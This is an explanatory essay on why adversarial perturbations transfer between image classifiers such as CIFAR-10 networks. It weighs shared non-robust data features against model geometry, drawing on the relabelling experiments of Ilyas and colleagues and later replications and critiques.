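# Why independently trained image classifiers share adversarial directions: common data features or common model geometry

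## Two explanations of why models share adversarial directions

An image classifier takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a label such as "cat" or "truck". Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels.

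An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, computed to make a model misclassify it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading network of the time, changed its label for the photograph. Random noise of the same size rarely changes the label.

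To find an effective change, an attacker uses the input gradient, which gives the direction in input space along which a model's loss rises fastest at a given input. The attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the slope of the loss with respect to the pixels, rather than the slope with respect to the weights used in training. For a model that takes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues point out that changing every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε, whereas the effects of random noise on individual pixels mostly cancel.

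The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats this step many times. For a limit of ε on the change to each pixel, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write one round as

x(next) = Π[ x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) ]

Here ∇L(x, y) is the input gradient of the loss for image x with correct label y, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Despite the word "descent" in its name, this version increases the loss. A targeted attack does use descent, to reduce the loss for a wrong class that the attacker chose in advance.

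Computing a gradient requires the model's weights, but a perturbation computed on one model, the source model, often fools a second one, the target model, whose weights the attacker never saw. The transfer rate is the share of perturbations made on the source model that also fool the target model. Targeted transfer also requires the target model to give the same wrong class as the source model. *TRS* (2021), a paper on making groups of models harder to fool together, adds the condition that both models classify the clean image correctly, because otherwise the target model's ordinary mistakes would count as transfer.

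Transfer is surprising if adversarial perturbations exploit accidents of a particular network, because two networks trained separately should have different accidents. The cosine between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions is zero on average and typically about 0.02 in size. If the input gradients of two models at the same image have an average cosine of even 0.1, something must have made them similar. This cosine is the gradient alignment of the two models. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) averages it over a set of images to get one figure for a pair of models.

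There are two main explanations for why independently trained image classifiers share adversarial directions. The shared-feature explanation is that the models learned the same predictive but brittle patterns in the data. The geometric explanation is that similar architectures, starting weights or training procedures gave the models similar gradients, whether or not the shared directions help predict the label.

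### From aligned gradients to transfer

The link between alignment and transfer takes only a line of calculus, which Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, work through. Let g be the source model's input gradient at some image and h the target model's. The attacker takes a step of length e along g, so the perturbation is δ = e · g/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of g. For a small step, the target model's loss changes by about the dot product of the step with the target model's own gradient:

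rise in target loss ≈ δ · h = e × ‖h‖ × cos(g, h)

The length of the source gradient does not affect the result. An attacker with full access to the target model would step along h and raise the loss by e × ‖h‖, so the cosine is the transferred attack's effect as a fraction of the direct attack's. With a cosine of 0.2, the transferred attack raises the loss by a fifth as much, or needs a step five times as long to match it. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, the attacker steps along sign(g), and the effect depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, with more weight on the pixels where h is large in magnitude.

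Most experiments on this subject measure transfer rather than the cosine. Transfer is an imperfect proxy for the cosine because, as the formula shows, it depends as much on the size of the target model's gradient as on the alignment. The margin, which is the distance from the image to the boundary where the predicted class changes, matters just as much. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured these distances for networks that read handwritten digits. Along the adversarial direction, the source model's boundary was 1.64 from the image on average, and the two models' boundaries were only 0.32 apart, while the perturbations had length 5. A perturbation that goes so far past the boundary can transfer even when the alignment is modest.

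The gradient is also only the best of many directions that work. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a space with enough dimensions contains a set of 1/α² (rounded down) mutually perpendicular directions that each have a cosine of at least α with a given gradient. For α = 0.2, the set has 25 directions.

The formula can also fail when the loss is curved, because it treats the loss as linear. *TRS* proves bounds on transfer that depend on both gradient similarity and model smoothness. If the models are not smooth, their decision boundaries can be very close together while their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere, and perturbations then transfer despite a cosine near zero.

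This problem also appears in experiments. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) reports nearly perpendicular gradients between large networks trained on a thousand classes of photographs, although untargeted perturbations did transfer among them. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) reports that a little adversarial training of the source model makes its perturbations transfer better even though its gradients become less similar to the target model's, because the gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity.

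A small recent comparison, *FlyHack* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It compares 50 models built on the wiring of the fly's visual system with six small convolutional networks (networks that slide small filters across the image). At a fixed perturbation size, transfer was higher among the fly models (0.61) than between convolutional networks of equal size (0.50). When perturbations were scaled to each source model, the order reversed, with 0.15 for the fly models and 0.29 for the convolutional networks. The mean gradient cosines, 0.14 and −0.08 respectively, do not depend on the scaling. The convolutional figures come from only six ordered pairs per condition, so I would not rely on them, but a ranking that reverses with the choice of perturbation size is a poor measure of gradient alignment.

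### Useful features, robust and non-robust

The claim that the models learned the same features is vague without a definition of a feature. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives definitions for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a single number, shifted and scaled to have mean zero and variance one over the data distribution. E denotes the average over images and labels from that distribution, and Δ(x) denotes the set of perturbations that the attacker may apply to image x.

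- A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. It correlates with the correct label.
- A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where the minimum runs over all δ in Δ(x). The correlation survives even when the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for every image.
- A feature is *useful and non-robust* if it is ρ-useful for some ρ bounded away from zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. The attacker can turn its correlation with the label negative.

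The definitions don't depend on whether people can see the feature. Robustness is relative to Δ, so a feature can be robust against one size of perturbation and non-robust against a larger one. The definition also allows some odd mixtures, such as a robust useful feature added to a fragile useless one. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, extend the definitions to many classes and require that the features belong to the data, meaning that they are correlated with the distribution and not merely present in one network.

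The shared-feature explanation from Ilyas and colleagues uses a simple model in which a classifier adds up weighted features and outputs the sign of the total. Ordinary training rewards a feature for being useful, whether or not it is robust. Because the features belong to the data distribution, classifiers trained on independent samples from it will probably use similar ones, and a perturbation that flips a feature for one classifier will flip it for the other. Ilyas and colleagues allow that some adversarial perturbations may have other causes.

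### A two-coordinate example

Suppose an "image" consists of two numbers, and two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. The numbers average (1, 0.1) in class +1 and (−1, −0.1) in class −1. Within each class, they are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation 1 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

The second coordinate is a copy of the first at a tenth of the scale, so the two are equally predictive. A classifier that uses only the sign of either one is right 84 per cent of the time. In the terms above, each coordinate (once rescaled to variance one) is a 0.71-useful feature. If an attacker can move the input by up to 0.2, the worst case lowers the first feature's correlation with the label from 0.71 to 0.57, so it is still a robust feature. The second feature's correlation falls from 0.71 to −0.71, so it is useful but non-robust.

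Ilyas and colleagues study this kind of problem in general. The best rule weights each coordinate by its class mean divided by its variance, which is 1/1 for the first and 0.1/0.01 for the second, so the weights are proportional to (1, 10). Using both coordinates raises accuracy to 92 per cent but makes the classifier brittle. The boundary is the line where the first coordinate plus ten times the second equals zero, and the class mean (1, 0.1) is 2/√101, or about 0.2, from that line. The distance would be 1 for a classifier that used only the first coordinate.

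The shortest step across the boundary is almost entirely along the second coordinate. It moves (1, 0.1) to about (0.98, −0.10), where the first coordinate still looks like class +1 but the second is typical of class −1. This is the sense in which a perturbation "flips a feature".

Two such classifiers fitted to separate large samples, with no images in common, will both end up with weights close to (1, 10), because the data distribution determines the best answer. A linear classifier's input gradient points along its weights or directly against them, depending on the label, so the two classifiers' gradients align. Even if one had weights of (1, 8) and the other (1, 12), their cosine would exceed 0.999, and perturbations would transfer with almost no loss. A third classifier that used only the first coordinate would have a cosine of about 0.1 with them. The step of 0.2 that brings an average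 image to the first two classifiers' boundaries would move it only 0.02 towards the third's.

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves a more general result about linear classifiers. If two linear classifiers with bounded weights and inputs are trained by any procedure on independent samples of size n, and each is correct and confident on well over half of its own sample, then with probability at least 1 − 4/n², a single direction is adversarial for both on a large part of both samples. The proof constructs this direction from the data points that the two classify correctly, and does not depend on how either was trained.

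However, sharing an adversarial direction is a weaker condition than having aligned gradients. Charles and colleagues draw two lines that separate the same points at such different angles that the most natural attack on one never crosses the other. This doesn't happen in my example because large samples determine the best values of its two weights, but real networks have much more freedom.

### The geometric explanation, strong and weak

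The geometric explanation has two forms that are easily confused. In the strong form, alignment does not depend on patterns that predict labels. Suppose we add a third coordinate to the example, with mean zero in both classes and standard deviation 0.01, so that it carries no information about the label. Suppose also that a classifier starts with a weight of 50 on this coordinate and weights of (1, 10) on the other two. Training barely changes the weight of 50, because the coordinate hardly varies and the weight lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point. But the classifier's gradient now lies almost entirely along the third coordinate, and a step of 0.04 in that direction moves the class mean to the boundary. If a second classifier is left with the same weight, the two share an adversarial direction that does not help predict the label.

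In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) call much the same situation "World 1", where a classifier puts a large weight on a coordinate that does not generalise to natural images. They call the case where the attacked features are useful "World 2".

The toy version shows a problem with the strong form. If the leftover weight is +50 in one classifier and −50 in the other, the cosine between their gradients is −0.92, and over many pairs with random signs the cosines average about 0.04. An architecture may make the cosines large in magnitude by confining gradients to a few directions, but something else, such as shared starting weights, must determine the sign for the cosines to be positive on average.

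Some research supports the idea that architectures prefer certain input directions. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, compute an ordered list of the directions a given architecture prefers before it is trained on any data. Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2024), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, propose that training changes the curvature of a network's response only along certain directions, which depend on the architecture.

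In the weak form, training on the same data leads models to the same brittle function, even though a robust function would have been just as accurate. The shared direction may well predict labels, but the weak form adds a reason why every model ends up relying on it. The two-coordinate example falls outside the weak form, because ignoring the second coordinate lowers accuracy by eight points.

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove that for small networks and data in well-separated clusters, training can converge to a non-robust network even when a robust one fits the data. The perturbation that fools the non-robust network depends only on the data distribution, so it also fools other networks trained in the same way. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) contains a related proof for attacks on the training images.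 *Feature Averaging* (2024) traces the bias toward non-robust networks to how training shapes hidden units: each learns a weighted average of useful features instead of keeping them separate.

So the data and the training procedure can both be necessary, and "data or geometry?" is sometimes a badly posed question. Stevinson and colleagues' account is another example. It relies on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as directions that overlap and interfere. The attack exploits this overlap inside the network, but correlations in the data determine which features overlap.

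### What each explanation predicts

The way to tell the explanations apart is to change one ingredient of training and see whether the alignment survives.

| Change | Shared features | Geometric, strong form | Geometric, weak form |
|---|---|---|---|
| New images from the same distribution | Alignment survives if the samples are large | Alignment survives | Alignment survives if the samples are large |
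| Images from a different distribution | Alignment survives only through features useful in both | Alignment survives | Alignment falls unless training finds a similar brittle function in both |
| New labels for the same images | Gradients turn towards whatever predicts the new labels; with random labels, alignment on fresh images disappears | Gradients keep their old directions | Gradients turn, but two models given the same new labels still agree, even if the labels are random |
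| Different architecture | Alignment survives where both architectures can learn the feature | Alignment falls if the architecture was the cause | Alignment survives if training favours the same brittle function in both |
| Independent starting weights | Little change | Alignment falls if a common start was the cause | Little change if training reaches the same function from any start |
| Different learning objective | Alignment falls if the new objective penalises or ignores the non-robust features | Alignment changes only if the training dynamics do | Alignment through the brittle function falls if the new objective leads to the robust one |

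Some of these rows are much more informative than others. Testing on models trained on new images from the same distribution does almost nothing to separate the explanations, since the prediction in all three columns is survival. A fall in alignment after a change of architecture is ambiguous, because the two architectures may have picked up different useful features from the same data. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that an architecture's preferred directions influence which features of CIFAR-10 it uses, and Engstrom and colleagues grant that some useful features may be learnable only by certain architectures. Survival across very different architectures is more informative, because it is hard to explain by anything specific to one of them.

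The choice of measure can cause a similar confusion. Crawford and colleagues separate perturbations that use data features from "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of weights, by checking whether a perturbation also changes the output of other networks. Those networks have the same architecture and training procedure, with different random starts. On this measure alone, a direction that all of them shared because of their architecture would pass for a data feature, so it matters that Crawford and colleagues also check whether a new model can learn anything about clean images from such perturbations.

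The strong form is most open to refutation in its prediction about labels. Under the shared-feature explanation, but not the strong form, the direction in which a model is vulnerable carries information about the correct class of unperturbed images. To test this, one can perturb training images towards a wrong class, label them with that class, and train a new model on them. The new model should do better than chance on clean test images with their correct labels if the perturbations contain useful features, but not if the strong form is the full explanation. The weak form predicts the same result as the shared-feature explanation whenever the brittle function draws on predictive patterns. Distinguishing those two requires a task where a robust function would have been just as accurate, and a change to the training procedure alone that makes models learn that function.

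## Training on adversarially relabelled images

Ilyas and colleagues ran this test on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as "dog", "bird" and "insect". Their procedure has five steps.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the original images and labels. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers.
2. Choose a target class t for every training image. In the random-target set, t is a uniform random draw from all the classes. In the fixed-target set, t is the next class in the list, so every cat becomes a "deer" and every dog a "frog".
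3. Run a targeted PGD attack on the ResNet-50 to lower its loss for class t. On CIFAR-10 the attack takes 100 steps, and the whole perturbation has length at most 0.5 on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, that is about 2 of the 255 brightness steps for each number.
4. Save the perturbed image with t as its label.
5. Train a new model on the saved images alone, then test it on ordinary, unperturbed test images with their correct labels.

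The saved training set looks mislabelled to a person. In the fixed-target set, every photograph of a dog still looks like a dog but is labelled "frog". In the random-target set, each label is drawn at random from all ten CIFAR-10 classes, including the image's own, so the label is independent of what the photograph shows and about one image in ten keeps its correct label by chance.

### Why the fixed-target set is the stricter test

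With random targets, the visible content of an image has no relation to its training label, so it neither helps nor hurts the new model. With fixed targets, the visible content predicts the training label perfectly but predicts the wrong label for every test image. A model that learned only this mapping, such as labelling dogs as frogs, would score zero on the test set. To beat chance, the new model has to rely on the perturbations, even though the visible content is a reliable and much more obvious cue during training.

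The fixed-target set also avoids a problem with random targets. An attack towards a random class may shift robust features slightly towards that class, and because those features are otherwise unrelated to the label, a new model could learn from the shift. Engstrom and colleagues give this as one of the main reasons for building the fixed-target set. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, so the robust features in that set still point to the original class rather than the one given by the training label.

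The two-coordinate example from earlier shows how demanding this is. The source classifier has weights (1, 10), the first coordinate is the robust feature, and with two classes the fixed target is the opposite class. If the attacker moves every point by 0.2, points from class +1 average about (0.98, −0.10) and are labelled −1. A new linear classifier, fitted to the relabelled points by least squares, gets weights proportional to about (−1, 10). The second weight has the correct sign and the first has the wrong sign. On clean points, the contributions of the two coordinates cancel on average, so the classifier's accuracy is 50 per cent. With random targets, the same step of 0.2 gives 68 per cent. The fixed-target classifier also reaches 68 per cent if the step grows to 0.3.

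So a fixed-target score at chance would not prove that the perturbations lack useful features, since the robust features might have cancelled them out. A score well above chance is much more informative. If the source is the earlier classifier with a leftover weight of 50 on an uninformative third coordinate, the new classifier learns that coordinate as a nearly perfect cue for the new labels, but its accuracy on clean points is about 48 per cent, even with the larger step of 0.3. Engstrom and colleagues make the same argument about their "World 1".

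### Accuracy on ordinary images

The new models did much better than chance on both collections, as Ilyas and colleagues report.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target set | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| Uniform guessing | 10% | 11% |

The 64.4 per cent in the Restricted ImageNet column is far above what a model trained on the fixed-target set would score by always giving the most common training label, which would be right on at most about a tenth of the test images. Always answering "dog" would score 58 per cent if the test set keeps all the images from the original ImageNet categories in use, because "dog" pools 118 of those 203 categories. But a model trained on the fixed-target set has no reason to favour "dog", since all the dogs in that set have some other label.

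The results might also come from tuning to the test set, since Ilyas and colleagues searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. They note that accuracy on held-out relabelled images does not indicate accuracy on ordinary ones, so they report accuracy at the end of training instead of the best value along the way. They also tested the CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the random-target model scored 55 per cent and the fixed-target model 44 per cent. If tuning to the original test set explained the results, the fixed-target model's accuracy should have dropped on CIFAR-10.1.

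Scoring the fixed-target model against the shifted labels (every dog a "frog") on ordinary test images measures how far it relied on visible content. The model gave the shifted label 16.2 per cent of the time and the correct label 43.7 per cent of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues instead built the fixed-target set from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the new model gave the shifted label 65.5 per cent of the time and the correct label 5.8 per cent of the time. Small perturbations rarely change an adversarially trained model's predictions, so perturbations built from it contain few strong non-robust cues, and the new model learned the visible content with the wrong names. This control shows that the relabelling procedure produces good accuracy only when small perturbations can fool the source model.

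With random targets, the adversarially trained source still gave 25.2 per cent accuracy, well above chance. This fits the loophole described above, and Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributes part of the random-target accuracy to such faint robust cues. The fixed-target figure is therefore more reliable.

Nakkiran (2019) repeated the fixed-target experiment in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, using a smaller ResNet-18 and two kinds of PGD attack, one limiting the total length of the perturbation and the other limiting the change to each pixel. In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues repeated it with a ResNet-50 and got 33.4 per cent for fixed targets and 62.0 per cent for random targets.

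| Fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ResNet-50, length up to 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, ResNet-18, length up to 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ResNet-18, up to 8/255 per pixel value | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 33.4% | not reported |

Every score on correct labels is at least twice chance, so the basic finding holds, but the size of the effect is much less consistent. Between 2019 and 2026, the random-target score barely changed, while the fixed-target score fell by ten points with the same architecture and dataset.

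The third row also raises a problem for one of the original arguments. Engstrom and colleagues say that if PGD added only a small leak of useful non-robust features, the new model should still rely mainly on the robust ones, but theirs relied mainly on the non-robust ones. In Nakkiran's experiment with the per-pixel limit, the new model did rely mainly on the robust ones. Models can learn non-robust features in both cases, but whether a model relies on them more than on visible content seems to depend on the attack and the architecture.

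The 2026 replication also used CIFAR-10 and a convolutional network, so it adds no evidence about larger models or more varied data. The 2019 experiments on Restricted ImageNet still used the largest images among these results.

### What the perturbations must contain

The strong form of the geometric explanation predicts accuracy no better than chance, so these results are strong evidence against it as a full account of ordinary PGD perturbations. They also count against the mixtures that the definition of a non-robust feature allows, in which a robust useful feature is combined with a fragile useless one. An attack on such a mixture would flip only the useless part. The new model would then associate the robust part with the wrong label and fail on the test set, as Engstrom and colleagues point out.

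"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes only that adversarial vulnerability *can* arise from flipping features that help classify ordinary images. It explicitly leaves open the possibility that some adversarial examples are "bugs", and Nakkiran did construct perturbations that fool one network but neither transfer to others nor teach a new model anything useful. The relabelling result applies to the perturbations PGD finds when it is not steered away from useful features.

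Even for those perturbations, test accuracy doesn't measure how much of the perturbation is useful. A perturbation could consist of a small predictive part, which the new model learns, and a much larger useless part that reflects the source network's geometry. The toy example partly limits this possibility, because if the useless part pointed the same way in every image with a given target, the new model would learn it as an easy cue and then do badly on clean images. But if the useless part varied from image to image, the new model could treat it as noise. That part could still account for much of the cosine between two models' gradients, which the relabelling experiment does not measure.

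The relabelling result is also consistent with the weak form of the geometric explanation, because a brittle function can use predictive patterns. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, list the result among six phenomena that a theory of adversarial examples should explain. They propose that the perturbations encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". On this view, an attack on "frog" activates many unrelated features that overlap with it inside the network, and a new model trained on the perturbed images learns something about those features. This is an interpretation, as Gorton and Lewis did not run the relabelling experiment themselves. It predicts the same above-chance accuracy as the shared-feature explanation, so the accuracy figures can't be used to choose between the two.

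Another objection is that the new model is simply copying the old one through the perturbations, a form of distillation. The accuracy figures alone do not show whether the useful information comes from the old model in this way.

### From useful perturbations to transfer

The relabelling experiment does not directly show why perturbations transfer. A model trained on the fixed-target set has to use non-robust features, because nothing else in the set leads to the correct answer on test images. A model trained on ordinary images could rely on other features instead, and a perturbation that flips the non-robust ones would then not fool it. Explaining transfer requires showing that ordinary models use the same non-robust features as the source model.

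Ilyas and colleagues tried to fill this gap by comparing five architectures. They measured two quantities for each:

- the accuracy on ordinary test images of a model with that architecture, trained on the fixed-target set made with the ResNet-50;
- the rate at which perturbations made on the ResNet-50 fool a model with that architecture that had ordinary training.

An architecture that learns a lot from the ResNet-50's perturbations should also readily learn the same non-robust features from ordinary images, which would make it easier to fool. Consistent with this, architectures that scored higher after training on the fixed-target set were also more susceptible to transferred perturbations.

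Five points are very few for a claim like this. Ilyas and colleagues plot the relationship but give no correlation coefficient. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5 per cent significance test, and even an observed correlation of 0.9 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99. Two unrelated rankings of five items agree perfectly only once in 120 times, so perfect agreement would still be some evidence of a relationship, but it would not show how strong the relationship is.

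One alternative explanation is that some architectures are more fragile than others. In the formula for transfer, the rise in the target model's loss depends on the length of its gradient as well as the cosine. An architecture that responds strongly to faint patterns might both learn more from the fixed-target set and be easier to fool with any perturbation. Ilyas and colleagues also made the comparison with targeted transfer and found the same relationship. General fragility would explain why a model's predictions change, but not why they change to the class the attacker chose, so the targeted result is better evidence, although it comes from the same small number of architectures.

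A harder problem is that similarity to the ResNet-50 could cause both quantities. An architecture that processes images similarly may learn easily from the ResNet-50's perturbations, and the similar processing may also align its gradients with the ResNet-50's. The correlation would then appear even if shared features did not cause the alignment. The strong form of the geometric explanation still doesn't explain why any of the architectures beat chance after training on the fixed-target set. But the weak form predicts the whole pattern, since similar architectures would tend to learn similar brittle functions.

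Using several source architectures would help separate general learning ability from similarity to the source. If one architecture learned the most from every fixed-target set, general learning ability would explain much of the pattern. If each architecture learned most from sources that resembled it, similarity would be the better explanation. Using five architectures as both sources and targets would give 20 pairs of different architectures instead of results from one source, though the pairs would not be independent.

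Engstrom and colleagues later added a point to the plot from Nakkiran's non-transferring perturbations, and it fell on the trend line. It has low learnability and low transfer, as the shared-feature explanation predicts. However, it differs from the original five points in the kind of perturbation, not the architecture, so it doesn't remove the problem of similarity to the ResNet-50.

### The robustified training set

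Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment, in which they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training data. They started with an adversarially trained network and treated the activations in its second-to-last layer as the features it uses. For each training image x, they took another training image at random, changed its pixels by gradient descent until its activations were close to those of x, and gave the result the label of x. The random starting image has no relation to that label, so any feature the adversarially trained network does not use should no longer be predictive.

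They then trained a new network on this robustified set without adversarial training. The table gives its accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, on clean images and under attacks with perturbations of limited length.

| Training | Clean | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
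| Ordinary training, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The control set was built the same way, but with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. A new network trained on it had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness, so the gain in the third row does not come from the pixel optimisation alone. Ilyas and colleagues report the same pattern when the new network has a different architecture from the one used to build the set.

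Engstrom and colleagues use this result to argue against the idea that some standard ingredient of training, such as the optimiser or the ResNet design, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. The network in the third row uses all those ingredients and is still much more robust than usual. They add that they do not claim adversarial examples are "purely a result of the dataset".

Later tests found less robustness, though how much less depends on the type of attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the set, trained a ResNet-18 on it and tested the network with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that gives more reliable estimates than PGD alone. Accuracy was about 19 per cent against perturbations of length 0.5, close to the original 21.9, and about 12 per cent with a limit of 4/255 on each pixel value. Li and colleagues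 fairly conclude that the robustness is limited, but the lower figure comes from the per-pixel limit, which allows perturbations up to about 0.87 long, rather than from the stronger attack.

The details of training mattered more than the choice of attack. Removing data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) lowered accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of length 0.5 from 19.5 to 8.2 per cent, but lowered clean accuracy only from 81.8 to 77.8 per cent. Li and colleagues note that an earlier, more negative assessment by Tsilivis, Su and Kempe used no augmentation. The same robustified images can therefore give quite different amounts of robustness depending on the training procedure.

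Crawford and colleagues found an even larger gap with per-pixel limits. Their network trained on a robustified set classified 42.2 per cent of images correctly under attacks of up to 3/255, but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network classified 61.6 per cent correctly. The network was mostly vulnerable through features that it shared with the comparison networks, even though the set was supposed to contain only robust features. A robustified set does nothing about blind spots peculiar to one network, but when they applied their check for such blind spots, more than 90 per cent of the successful attacks at 8/255 also noticeably changed the comparison networks' outputs.

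Crawford and colleagues' explanation is that robust features are built from useful non-robust ones. An adversarially trained network combines these features in a way that resists small perturbations, while a network with ordinary training can use them separately when given images that contain them. If this is right, it may be impossible to remove non-robust features from a dataset without also changing how the network learns. The training procedure would also help determine which predictive patterns the networks share, as the weak form of the geometric explanation requires. The evidence has a gap, however, because the robustified images only approximate what the adversarially trained network uses, and flaws in their construction could have let non-robust features survive.

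## Whether relabelled images carry data features or copy the first model

The second network's above-chance accuracy after training on the fixed-target set could mean that the perturbations contain predictive patterns from the data, or that training on them made it a partial copy of the first network, which generated them. Both could be true, since a copy of a good classifier will also rely on predictive patterns. The dispute is about what the second network copies and what makes the copying possible.

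### Leakage of robust features

Some of the random-target accuracy may come from weak robust cues that the attack adds. Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack that can move it by 0.1. With random targets, the attack raises the feature's correlation with the assigned label from 0 to 0.1. With fixed targets, it raises the correlation only from −1 to −0.9, so a model trained on these images would still learn to associate the feature with the wrong class.

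Goh measured how much a new model could learn this way on CIFAR-10. He took ten features, one for each class, from a linear classifier trained to resist perturbations. Because the features are linear, he could calculate their robustness exactly instead of estimating it with an attack. One requirement was that at least 80 per cent of the classifier's predictions on test images stay the same under every perturbation of length up to 0.25. He then trained a second linear classifier on the relabelled images, using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary images. It scored 23.5 per cent after training on the random-target set and 6.81 per cent after training on the fixed-target set, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

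Goh gives the first score as 23.5 per cent "out of 88%", but the 88 should be 63.3. Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3 per cent for the random-target set on CIFAR-10 and 87.9 per cent on Restricted ImageNet. Goh seems to have read the wrong column, since the 44 per cent given for the fixed-target set is the CIFAR-10 result. The correct figure makes the possible leak larger. Measured above chance, the robust features reach 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter, instead of about a sixth.

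This ratio shows how much accuracy the leak could have supplied, not necessarily how much it did. The network that scored 63.3 per cent may have classified the same images correctly by other means. However, ten linear features are a crude probe, and Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, which features from a robust deep network might raise.

Goh checked robustness up to a length of 0.25, while the original attack used lengths up to 0.5, so the attack might have flipped some features he counted as robust. This is unlikely to matter much. If the attack had flipped those features in the fixed-target set, they would have pointed to the assigned class, and the linear classifier would have beaten chance. It scored only 6.81 per cent, and Goh found no evidence of leakage in that set.

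### Learning from another model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argues that the relabelling experiment is a disguised form of distillation, in which a new model learns from an old model's outputs. To show that perturbations are unnecessary, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, which gave 63.1 per cent accuracy on test images. He used it to label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 it labelled incorrectly, leaving the images unaltered and the wrong labels in place. A new ResNet-18 trained on these alone reached 49.7 per cent accuracy on the ordinary test set.

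Wallace next trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits, to 99.1 per cent accuracy, and had it label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels classified 91.04 per cent of real digits correctly. When Wallace rescaled the clothing pictures to match the average brightness and contrast of the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5 per cent.

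Engstrom and colleagues reply that these experiments also transmit features. A half-trained network might label a horse "frog" because the background is green. Green backgrounds do go with frogs, so a new network that learns this association from the wrong labels will classify some real frogs correctly. The clothing result is stranger because the images contain no digits. But a digit classifier responds to strokes and curves wherever they occur, and its labels for thousands of garments may contain information about which shapes it associates with which digits.

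The images in Wallace's training sets are unchanged, so all the information about the first network is in the labels. In the fixed-target set, the label depends only on the original class, so the labels contain no information about the first network and any useful information has to be in the perturbation. Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn a good deal from wrong labels, but they don't show what a perturbation contains.

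In his smallest example, Wallace placed 32 points at random in a square, gave each a random label, and trained a small network until it classified all 32 correctly. He then moved the points across that network's boundary, by at most 0.12 in each coordinate, and trained a new network on the moved points with the wrong labels. The new network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Guessing does that well only about 1 per cent of the time, so the new network probably copied labels that the first had memorised. No feature of the data could have predicted those labels, because they were random.

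This example shows that copying through perturbations does not require useful features, but also why copying alone does not explain the CIFAR-10 result. Wallace tested on the same 32 points that the first network had memorised. On new points with random labels, both networks would be right half the time. Ilyas and colleagues tested on photographs that neither network had seen during training, so a copied function could be accurate only if it also predicted the correct classes for new photographs.

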